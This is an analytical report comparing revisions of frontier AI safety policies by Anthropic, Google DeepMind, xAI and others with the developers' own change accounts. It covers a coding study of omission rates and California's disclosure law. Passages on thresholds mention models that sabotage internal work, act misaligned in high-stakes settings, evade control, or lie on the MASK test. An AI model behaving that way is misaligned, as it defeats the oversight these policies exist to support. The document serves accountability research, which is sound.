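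The usual reply to complaints about the pause is that Anthropic's commitments were never absolute. Footnote 17 made them conditional, as Williams and Freund point out, and version 2.2 also let the board change the policy after consulting the Trust. Williams and Freund say the rewrite changed Anthropic's starting point from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

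That reply is correct about the text, but it doesn't show that little changed. The footnote applied only if another developer's weak safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic continue without showing that such a risk exists. Being able to amend a promise also doesn't make it optional while it is in force. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic gave many people the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

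The reply also complicates the official explanation. The more footnote 17 already protected Anthropic against careless competitors, the less their carelessness explains why the company had to rewrite the policy, particularly since Anthropic says the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen.

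## Updates described as minor or clarifying

Anthropic has made six smaller updates to the RSP: versions 2.1 and 2.2 in 2025, and versions 3.1 to 3.4 in 2026. It described several of the edits as minor or as clarifications, which gives readers a reason not to compare the texts. A clarification leaves the obligation as it was, while a minor change may alter it but shouldn't much affect how Anthropic handles a dangerous model.

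| Edit | Anthropic's description | What changed | Does the description hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, thresholds | "Minor updates clarifying" them | A new weapons threshold, and no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | No |
| 2.2, insiders | "A minor revision" | ASL-3 security excludes employees with access to systems that handle model weights | Doubtful |
| 3.1, AI research threshold | A clearer definition | A new baseline, and the harder of two readings | Partly |
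| 3.1, pausing | A clearer statement of an existing freedom | Nothing that Anthropic must do | Yes |
| 3.3, terminology | "Minor terminology changes" | Probably the new name for the sabotage threshold | Yes |
| 3.4, external review | "Clarifies" that reviewers can divide a report | No single reviewer has to see the whole report | Doubtful |

### The promise to define ASL-4 in advance

In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". The company would then know how to recognise an ASL-4 model before it trained any ASL-3 models. The commitment covered both the capabilities that would count as ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is close to having those capabilities.

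Anthropic had committed to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. In October 2024, it reworded this commitment in version 2.0 of its policy without mentioning the change in the changelog. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic first stated clearly that it had dropped the commitment, writing in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) that it had "decided not to maintain" it.

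Version 2.1 replaces the old promise, which applied before training, with one that applies when Anthropic upgrades a model's safeguards. Anthropic will then add any thresholds for which the new safeguards would be insufficient and check that the model is far enough below them. The new promise requires Anthropic to define these thresholds, but not the tests for them.

Anthropic's stated reason is that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so planning one whole level ahead would add needless complexity. That is a fair reason to stop organising the work by level, but Anthropic could still have promised to define tests for the next threshold in each area before training a model that reached the current one. The edit is therefore only "partly explained".

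The changelog discloses the removal. But Anthropic called the update minor only in a note on its version page, and that note mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds and leaves out the one it replaced. Someone who read only that note would think Anthropic had added a commitment without removing one.

The update also strengthened the policy, rather than only clarifying it, by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined such help as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

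### The dispute of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the same day, reported that the company had not defined ASL-4, despite promising to in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

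After publication, Anthropic told Obsolete that the current RSP did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this reply, but noted that the original promise had also covered warning sign evaluations. It also stated in a correction that the version page didn't highlight the change to the promise, but a redline linked from that page discussed it.

The correction doesn't name the redline, and Anthropic lists none for version 2.1. It was almost certainly the redline for version 2.2, which Anthropic had published eight days earlier. Version 2.2 repeats the changelog entry from March, so its redline would contain the entry. But a redline from 2.1 to 2.2 marks only what changed between those versions, so the entry would appear as unmarked text, and the redline would not show a crossed-out promise.

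A commenter under the article cited a better source, the last page of version 2.1. Anthropic issued two files under that version number, and the earlier one, stored on 2 April 2025, already contains the entry, so Anthropic didn't add it in response to the criticism.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, repeated the article's charge, then retracted it after an Anthropic employee told him it was false. The employee said that the policy specified ASL-4 thresholds and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them. Samin apologised and said he had remembered the 2023 promise as being about thresholds. But the article's author then quoted the old text, which promised evaluations.

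Samin was wrong that the policy had no ASL-4 thresholds, but he was right that Anthropic had dropped a promise and that the version page didn't mention it, so he retracted more than he needed to. The employee also mistakenly named "AI R&D-4" as one of the ASL-4 thresholds. Despite its name, that threshold required only ASL-3 security.

Anthropic had withdrawn this promise seven weeks before it released Opus 4, so the release did not break it. The practical loss may also have been small, since Anthropic tested the model against higher thresholds before release. However, Anthropic still hadn't described the ASL-4 safeguards and only planned to add more about them "in a future update".

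### The insider footnote in version 2.2

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. It mainly changed a footnote about which employees the ASL-3 Security Standard has to stop from stealing model weights.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |

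The new footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, so an employee with no particular skill would qualify. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but the footnote now excludes those best placed to take the weights. The definitions also overlap, because an employee who could request access but hasn't received it counts as a basic risk under one sentence and a sophisticated one under the next.

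Anthropic disclosed the edit thoroughly, with a redline, a note on the version page and a changelog entry that gives the direction of the change and a reason for it. Anthropic argues that the danger at its weapons threshold comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (one that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. The few employees who could steal the model therefore add little risk. At the lower AI research threshold, the main danger is a model that sabotages work inside the company, which doesn't require stolen weights.

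The argument depends on the number of employees being small, but Anthropic gives no figure and the footnote sets no limit. A narrower edit could have excluded a capped group, or only people with persistent access. The argument also does not account for the possibility that a single thief could publish the weights, giving many people a model without safeguards. If theft matters so little, it is unclear why the standard still has to stop criminals and corporate spies. The reason supports some relaxation but not one of unknown size, so the result is "partly explained".

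Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the scope and timing of the edit. Anthropic hadn't explained what "systems that process model weights" covered, so he guessed that a high fraction of technical staff might have the relevant access. He also doubted that the company could be highly protected against organised cybercrime, which the standard still covers, because hackers typically break in by taking over an insider's account. Under the old standard, security-minded staff could judge Anthropic's protection by considering how easily they could steal the weights themselves, and he thought the edit made that check less useful.

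He was somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic's argument about weapons, but not to the one about AI research. ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, including ones that could seriously speed up research for whoever stole them. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to him publicly, so its stated reason remains the one in the changelog.

Calling the update "minor" is fair if the excluded group is a handful of engineers, but not if it includes most of the technical staff. Anthropic knew the group's size and could have shown which was true by publishing a rough range.

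### What the timing adds

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance. The RSP required ASL-3 security once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it, so Anthropic might have fallen short before 14 May if its measures met the new footnote but not the old one. He also saw innocent explanations: Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or kept the weights only in secure storage until the policy changed. It might also have reached its decision about Opus 4 after the edit, though he thought that would be troubling in itself.

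Comparing the texts shows how the requirement changed. The dates show that the old version never governed a released ASL-3 model, and that outsiders had eight days to notice the edit and object before it applied to one. This short notice was Greenblatt's main complaint about the process, because he thinks much of the value of a published policy comes from letting people criticise it in advance.

The dates are weaker evidence about why Anthropic made the edit. Companies are more likely to find flaws in a rule when they are about to apply it, so honest corrections will also cluster just before a release. Suppose a company would make such an edit at that point 60% of the time if it couldn't meet the old standard, and 30% of the time if it could. An edit at that point would then double the odds that Anthropic couldn't meet the standard, so a reader who had put the probability at 25% (odds of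 1 to 3) should raise it to 40% (odds of 2 to 3). These numbers are invented. If the real ones are at all similar, the timing justifies asking Anthropic about compliance but not accusing it of a breach.

One person replied to Greenblatt that nobody fully understands these risks in advance, so a company using unbiased judgment would sometimes lower a requirement at the last minute. Greenblatt accepted that a reasonable company might occasionally do this, but thought it should count against the company by default, particularly without a satisfactory explanation. The same person suggested a short public comment period before changes take effect. That would make late edits less suspicious, because critics could respond before the company relied on them.

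Publication dates also don't show when Anthropic decided on the edit. The board had to approve it, so the work presumably began some time before 14 May. Dated records of that approval, the decision about Opus 4, and any security assessment against the old footnote would be much better evidence. Greenblatt didn't think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal. He praised Anthropic for making its edits easy to see and considered most other companies' policies worse.

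### Version 3.1 and the AI research threshold

On its version page, Anthropic describes two updates in version 3.1 and writes that neither would "significantly change the substance" of the policy. Anthropic is more candid in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), where it calls the changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the AI research threshold.

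Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic says readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and that it meant the rate of improvement. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, a factor of 9² = 81.

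In the same example, suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity and this fully doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. Algorithms would then contribute 3² = 9 and computing power would still contribute 3, for a total of 27. A model with this effect would reach the threshold on the productivity reading but fall well short of it on the reading Anthropic chose.

The 2024 definition already referred to effective compute, so the choice of that measure looks like a clarification of what Anthropic had meant. The new baseline is a substantive change, because Anthropic now compares progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" rather than with the average for 2018 to 2024. The threshold is harder to reach if progress without AI's help would now be faster than that average, and easier if it would be slower. Nobody can observe that hypothetical rate, so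 it has to be estimated. The threshold matters because it defines the "highly capable" models that can trigger a delay or a compulsory outside review.

The statement about pausing is a genuine clarification. Appendix A now states that its commitments don't prevent Anthropic from holding back a model in other circumstances, and that the company "would strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic was always free to pause, so the addition doesn't remove any commitment. But it requires the company only to consider a pause, and doesn't restore the promise to pause that Anthropic removed in February.

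The redline shows all five material changes that Zhu counted in the small update from 3.0 to 3.1, so Anthropic did not conceal them. But the changelog and version page leave two of the five unidentified, if identifying a change includes giving its direction. For example, the changelog's line on "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports" doesn't indicate whether the feedback now counts for more or less.

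### The trust's powers and the weapons threshold

Version 3.2 made substantive changes, and Anthropic didn't describe it as minor. Under version 3.1, the company chose external reviewers "in consultation with" its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust must now approve the choice. It can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, even when the policy wouldn't otherwise require one, and it receives regular briefings. These changes clearly strengthen the policy, although a review requested by the trust may be private. Anthropic describes all the changes in its changelog but doesn't give a reason for them.

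In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Comparing versions 3.1 and 3.4 shows that the edit broadened the threshold in some respects and narrowed it in others.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" attackers | Substitute for one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists |
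| Who it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Size of the harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model that helped people make a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 could now reach the threshold but wouldn't have before. But a model that gave an expert team significant help without being able to replace the specialist it lacked might have reached the old threshold and would miss the new one. Under Zhu's rule, this is a weakening with the mixed flag. The stated reason would justify almost any revision to the threshold, and the account omits that the edit made the threshold easier to reach in some cases and harder in others.

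Version 3.3 also "refines" when Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports. The trigger used to be a public release significantly more capable than the models in the latest report. Anthropic now compares the release with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card (the document that accompanies a new model). If it released a much stronger model with a full analysis, then another that was only slightly stronger, the second would have needed its own analysis under the old wording but not under the new. This may avoid repetition, but it also means the duty applies less often, which readers wouldn't learn from the word "refines".

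The terminology changes do seem minor. "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" became "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but the definition under the heading stayed the same.

### The five changes in version 3.4

The changelog for version 3.4 is the best of the six. In it, Anthropic numbers each change and gives a reason for most of them, including those that loosen the policy.

The first change in version 3.4 revises the AI research threshold again. Progress must now be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, as well as double the rate it would expect without that help. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to 3, and AI restores it to 9. Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly factor, so AI has doubled the rate (3² = 9). This would have met that part of the test in version 3.1, but version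 3.4 would require a factor of 81 (9²).

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which steady progress gives less reason to expect. That reason explains the edit, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the July edit makes the threshold harder to reach, and in April Anthropic chose the more demanding of two readings. Readers can check whether the next revision makes the threshold harder or easier to reach.

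Two other changes loosen the policy, and Anthropic discloses both:

- At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Reports, where previously all staff with regular clearance did. The rest get minimally redacted copies. Anthropic cites highly sensitive information and the company's growth, which explains the edit, though a fixed minimum will cover a shrinking share of a growing staff.
- A report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wants to avoid adding recent developments at short notice. A model released in those last weeks can therefore be missing, though it may need a separate analysis.

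A fourth change requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report. This is stricter than before, but the company notes that its previous report already met the standard.

Only the fifth change is described as a clarification. It lets several outside reviewers divide a report between them, as long as at least one reads each part. Under version 3.1, reviewers received the report with only legally necessary redactions, and the natural reading was that each would see all of it. Dividing the report may bring in better specialists, but a reviewer who sees only the biology section can't judge the overall level of risk.

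One further change, to which internal models a Risk Report must cover, appears in none of the prose accounts. In version 3.1, a report had to cover an internal model if it posed significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for weapons. By version 3.4, only risks from misalignment or automated research trigger this requirement. The closest changelog entries concern the extra analyses and the 30-day rule. The change may be justified, since outsiders can't ask an internal model for help with a weapon, but they could still steal it. The redlines should show which update made the change, but a reader would have to know to look for it.

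## How often developers' explanations leave changes out

The Anthropic and OpenAI revisions drew critics who compared the texts closely, so these revisions may not be typical. In a preprint, Zhu counted omissions across all developers with published frameworks. The counts give a rough idea of how much a reader would miss by relying on a developer's own account.

### What the study counted

Zhu's corpus has 43 framework files from twelve developers, including files that a developer replaced without a new version number. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve developers. By METR's count, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments to publish such a policy by then.

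Zhu traced every commitment through twelve of the nineteen pairs of successive versions. Five of the others have a redline, and Zhu scored those as fully disclosed. Zhu left out the remaining two, RSP 2.1 and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, without explaining why.

The resulting spreadsheet has 710 rows, one for each commitment. Zhu classes each material change as announced, partly announced or silent. "Partly announced" means the developer's explanation mentions the commitment or its class but doesn't give the substance or direction of the change. In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, Zhu classes the exception for rivals' systems as announced and the footnote on fine-tuned models as silent.

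Zhu then calculates two rates for each revision:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI's revision made 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as left out, is (10 + 14)/42 = 0.57, and the lenient rate, which counts only unannounced changes, is 10/42 = 0.24.

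The strict rate is more useful to someone deciding whether they can read the developer's explanation instead of comparing the texts, because a vague mention doesn't tell them what changed. The lenient rate is fairer to a developer accused of never mentioning a change. Both rates weight every change equally, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as dropping one item from a list of risks to test for.

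### The results

In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly | Silent | Strict | Lenient | Weakened / strengthened / added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% | 47 / 10 / 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% | 56 / 4 / 26 |
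| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% | 30 / 2 / 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% | 17 / 7 / 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% | 6 / 10 / 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% | 11 / 13 / 57 |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% | 9 / 4 / 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% | 11 / 4 / 9 |
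| xAI, four revisions | 88 | – | – | – | – | – | 43 / 23 / 22 |

On the strict reading, developers' accounts of the eight revisions they explained leave out 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) and clearly announce the other 140. On the lenient reading, the accounts leave out 118 (30%). Zhu's 95% intervals for these shares are 59–69% and 26–35%.

These totals depend on which revisions we include. xAI has no rate because it published no account of its changes. If we counted all 88 of them as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Including redlined revisions would lower the rates, but probably not by much, because those updates seem to be small. Zhu traced one of them separately, from RSP 3.0 to 3.1, and including its five changes would lower the strict rate to 63%. The choice of unit matters more. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20% when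 Zhu counted sections of a policy instead of single commitments and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it.

There is only weak evidence that itemised changelogs and narrative announcement posts differ in how much they disclose. The strict rate is 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for narrative ones. Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions "narrative", and 13% produced a gap at least as large as the real one. On the lenient reading, the two forms are only three points apart.

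Length doesn't seem to help much either. Anthropic's account of RSP 3.0 has about 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 has 358 words and the lowest rate in the table. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items matters more, since its rank correlation with the strict rate is –0.58, against –0.24 for the number of words. But with only eight revisions, a rank correlation has to be about 0.74 in size to pass the usual 5% test. The correlation for items also shrinks to –0.13 if we divide the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. These data therefore don't establish that listing more changes discloses more, though it would make sense.

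On 1 January 2026, California began requiring large developers to justify material changes to their safety policies. The strict omission rate is 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. These rates show no improvement, but eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect.

### Weakened commitments

Zhu finds that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, counting removals and relocations as weakenings (230 of 306, though the rows of the study's own table add up to 307). In nine of the twelve traced revisions, most changes were weakenings. The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that developers added, so "75% of changes weakened the policy" would be a misquotation. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share to 48%, though that is probably too generous, since a new promise can be trivial. The study also counts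 a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening. Without these mixed changes, the 75% would be 70%.

Developers also failed to mention weakenings at a higher rate than strengthenings. On the strict reading, they did not mention 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions with an account, all except Anthropic's first.

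This result is more fragile than the overall rate. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, so developers were about equally likely to leave out a weakening or a strengthening altogether. The gap appears only in whether they described the change clearly. The gap also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, which clearly announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, Zhu's counts give 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022 for the original gap, from a test that treats every change as independent. When comparing the forms of account, Zhu warns that this kind of test overstates precision, because changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog.

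Developers' accounts therefore probably omit many weakenings or describe them vaguely. It is less clear whether developers in general treat weakenings differently from improvements.

### Who did the coding

Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. No other human coded the documents independently. Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the repeat coding that Zhu used to check reliability.

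Zhu's checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. After three repeat runs, Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run had disagreed, then had new model instances code them again without seeing the earlier answers. About 80 changes moved from silent to partly announced. The strict rate counts both classes as silent, so it fell only from 67% to 64%.

The line between "announced" and "partly announced" remained difficult. Zhu gave two other Claude models a sample of fifty rows, 33 of which required a choice among the three classes. To measure agreement, Zhu used Krippendorff's alpha, which is

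1 – (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. The models disagreed with Zhu on about 24% of the 33 rows. The reported alpha of about 0.60 implies that chance alone would have produced disagreement on around 60% of rows, since 1 − 0.24/0.60 = 0.60. This alpha is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few rows, and the intervals run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

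The coders agreed on whether an account mentioned a change at all in 94% of the rows, but disagreed about whether the mention was clear enough. This makes the comparison of weakenings with strengthenings less reliable, because the gap between them appears only among partly announced changes. The overall strict rate varied less between coders. On the same sample, it was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes and 58% using Zhu's.

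Claude is also Anthropic's product, and the corpus includes policies from Anthropic and its competitors. Zhu discloses using Claude but doesn't discuss this as a possible source of bias. Anthropic's strict rates are close to the average, so there is no obvious favoritism. However, Zhu's re-examination moved nine changes from partly announced to announced, most of them from RSP 3.0. Reversing them would raise that revision's strict rate from 67% to at most 78%. Zhu has released the materials needed for models from another company, or preferably people, to recode the sample.

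Even if every code is right, the rates measure only disclosure, not whether a developer's reasons explain its edits. A developer that listed every change and gave no reasons would score 0%, the best possible score. Stelling and colleagues praise RSP 3.0 for its "extensive public reasoning" and use it as an example of more transparent revision. Zhu finds that the same account fails to clearly identify two-thirds of the changes.

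### Google DeepMind's "sharpened" thresholds

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The document lists the earlier versions and their dates but not what changed, so the company's account of the changes is a blog post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. In it, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that the company had "sharpened" its definitions of Critical Capability Levels, its term for capability thresholds, to identify "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies".

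The table compares that account with selected edits, using the four labels from the earlier tables. The old wording comes from quotations in Zhu and in Stelling and colleagues, and the new wording comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | It speeds up substantially "from historical rates" | "Sharpened" to identify critical threats | Contradicted |
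| The model "can or has been used" to do this | It "has been used" to do this | The same | Unexplained |
| The weapons threshold mentions "dual-use scientific protocols" | It mentions "uplift in reference scenarios" | The same | Partly explained |
| Safety cases "will be updated" | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" | None | Unexplained |
| Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does | None | Unexplained |
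| No allowance for competitors' models | Competitors' weaker safeguards can count in favor of release | None | Unexplained |
| Safety case reviews before external launches | Also before large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | Internal use can also be risky | Explained |

A sharper definition should make it easier to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, but without the figure or the dates it is harder. "Historical rates" could also include recent years in which AI was already speeding up research, which would raise the threshold. If "sharpened" meant only that Google DeepMind was concentrating on more severe threats, we would expect the new definition to have a higher number, such as 4x, instead of no number.

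Zhu's note on this edit and Stelling and colleagues' table both concern the missing number, but the deletion of "can or" may matter at least as much. Under version 2.0, a model could reach the threshold by being capable of speeding up AI development, whereas under version 3.0 it must already have done so. Google DeepMind still sets "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, so the practical loss may be small. But neither greater precision nor a focus on severe threats explains why a company would wait for the acceleration to happen.

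The new weapons threshold fits the stated reason better, because it refers to additional harm "at severe scale". But the old definition named some of the work a model might help with, while the new one refers to "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe. Google DeepMind may have good security reasons for keeping those scenarios private, but its stated focus on severe threats doesn't explain why outsiders now have less to check a test result against.

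The post doesn't mention the provision on competitors. When Google DeepMind decides whether it has reduced the risk of misuse enough, it can now consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Google DeepMind doesn't promise here to acknowledge such a decision publicly or to remain more protective than its rival, both of which OpenAI promises in its similar exception.

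Flynn and colleagues are much more specific about what the company added. They describe, under separate headings, a new threshold for harmful manipulation and the extension of safety case reviews to internal use. They also attribute the update as a whole to "lessons learned" from earlier versions, but don't name any, so readers can't match a lesson to a particular change.

### A short changelog that did better

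In April 2026, Google DeepMind listed six changes in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and added a short section to the old blog post. The main additions were lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, and stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall but the new governance section as thin. That section is one paragraph long and doesn't name any body, so it doesn't replace the three councils that disappeared in version 3.0, and version 3.1 doesn't restore the "2x" either.

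Although this account has the lowest strict rate in the study, it doesn't clearly announce any of the six weakenings that Zhu found. One item in the list says only that the company "included more detail" on managing risk. The two texts show that some of this detail changes when Google DeepMind has to assess a model:

- Version 3.0 required a further assessment if a new version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 adds a second condition, that Google DeepMind believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.
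- A new footnote lets the company skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external releases, for example to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the remaining risk.

Some of the unlisted edits made the policy stricter. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting the risk from a dangerous model with "if, for example", which left room for other conditions. Google DeepMind deleted "for example" in version 3.1, so the listed conditions now read as requirements. The company had reason to publicize this change, so its omission suggests that whoever wrote the list summarized the new document without comparing it with the old one.

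Another unlisted edit changed the clause on revising the framework. Google DeepMind had promised that the framework would be "updated at least once a year" and now promises that it will be "reviewed" that often. Google DeepMind didn't defend this edit, though it could easily have done so, because the old wording could have forced it to make changes it didn't need.

### xAI's revisions without an account

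Because xAI gave no account of its four revisions, every edit is unexplained. The largest revision in 2025 came in August, when xAI replaced a draft from February. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had weakened several promises about outsiders:

- The draft committed xAI to having external red teams test its safeguards. They found no such commitment in the August version, only a statement that xAI "may also provide" outside testers or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications.
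- The draft committed xAI to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. The August version says that it "may notify" them.
- Elsewhere, "would" became "may".

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI lower scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing because of these edits. They point out that weaker public wording doesn't prove weaker practice, since a company can improve its internal procedures while simplifying its policy.

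Zhu reads the change to red-teaming slightly differently. The sentence about unredacted publications concerns disclosure, so Zhu gives it a separate row and matches the old testing commitment with another sentence in the new text. Zhu classifies the commitment as "weakened" because the new text drops the outside testers, while Stelling and colleagues conclude that no commitment to external testing of safeguards remains. These findings are compatible, but Zhu's comparison doesn't support the stronger claim that xAI "deleted its red-teaming commitment".

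In June 2026, xAI replaced one of the few numerical limits in its framework. The previous version allowed deployment only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That limit was lenient, but anyone with access to the model could check whether the model met it. The new version applies acceptance criteria with a margin of security to every risk xAI identifies. This covers more risks, but the passage Zhu quotes gives no figure for any of them.

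Readers can sometimes guess at xAI's reasons. For example, it retitled its Risk Management Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on "frontier AI frameworks" took effect, and the new title begins "Frontier Artificial Intelligence". xAI probably chose the new name to comply with the law, but it didn't say so, and compliance wouldn't explain the other edits. xAI also lost credit by not announcing the 23 commitments that Zhu found it had strengthened and the 22 it had added.

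### Microsoft, Meta and Naver

Microsoft has the highest strict rate, 86%, but with only 21 changes the interval runs from 65% to 95%. The six entries in its February 2026 changelog clearly identify three changes. The vague entry about its "update cadence" is typical of the rest.

Of the 54 changes that Meta didn't clearly announce in 2026, 42 were new commitments and only six were weakenings, so its strict rate of 67% is poor evidence that it hid weakenings. Its changelog may even overstate the best-known edit, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Under the old text, Meta already had to reduce a high risk to a moderate level, after which it could presumably have released the model. The new text allows release after that reduction, but requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards would withstand attacks. Zhu codes the change as a weakening with the mixed flag.

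The figures for Naver are the least reliable, since Zhu had only a summary of its old framework. Naver said in its press release that it had replaced "a single performance-based criterion" with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. That explains why it dropped the rule that a sixfold rise in performance triggers an early assessment, but not why it dropped the goal of evaluating systems every quarter, since it could have applied the new criteria on the old schedule.

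Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90% and Anthropic 100% for specifying how often each company evaluates its models. Both companies have since dropped the clauses that earned those scores.

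## What the law requires developers to say about a revision

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily explained their 2024 and 2025 revisions. California and the European Union now require some developers to explain changes to their frameworks. California requires a justification, while the EU's code calls for an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that neither requires a list of the commitments that changed.

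### California's thirty-day justification

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes "a material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within thirty days.

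A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup with less revenue can therefore change its framework without explaining why, however capable its models are.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". The bill uses a similar phrase in its definition of a frontier model, where it refers to changes to the model. Developers therefore have to make the first judgment about whether a change to their framework is material. Zhu's definition of a material change applies to each commitment, whereas California's duty applies to the framework as a whole. A developer could therefore argue that an edit to one clause of a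 long policy isn't material. This argument would be hard to defend if the edit changed the rule on when to withhold a model, but easier if it changed which committee receives a report.

Whether a developer must justify a change may also depend on the subject of the clause. The bill defines catastrophic risk by a list: expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. The list doesn't include manipulation, so OpenAI might not have owed anyone a justification if it had removed persuasion from its framework after the law took effect.

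The bill also doesn't specify what a justification must contain. A developer doesn't have to name the clauses it changed, quote the old wording or explain why a narrower edit wouldn't have been enough. It may redact the document for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, as long as it describes the redaction. It doesn't have to keep the old version online.

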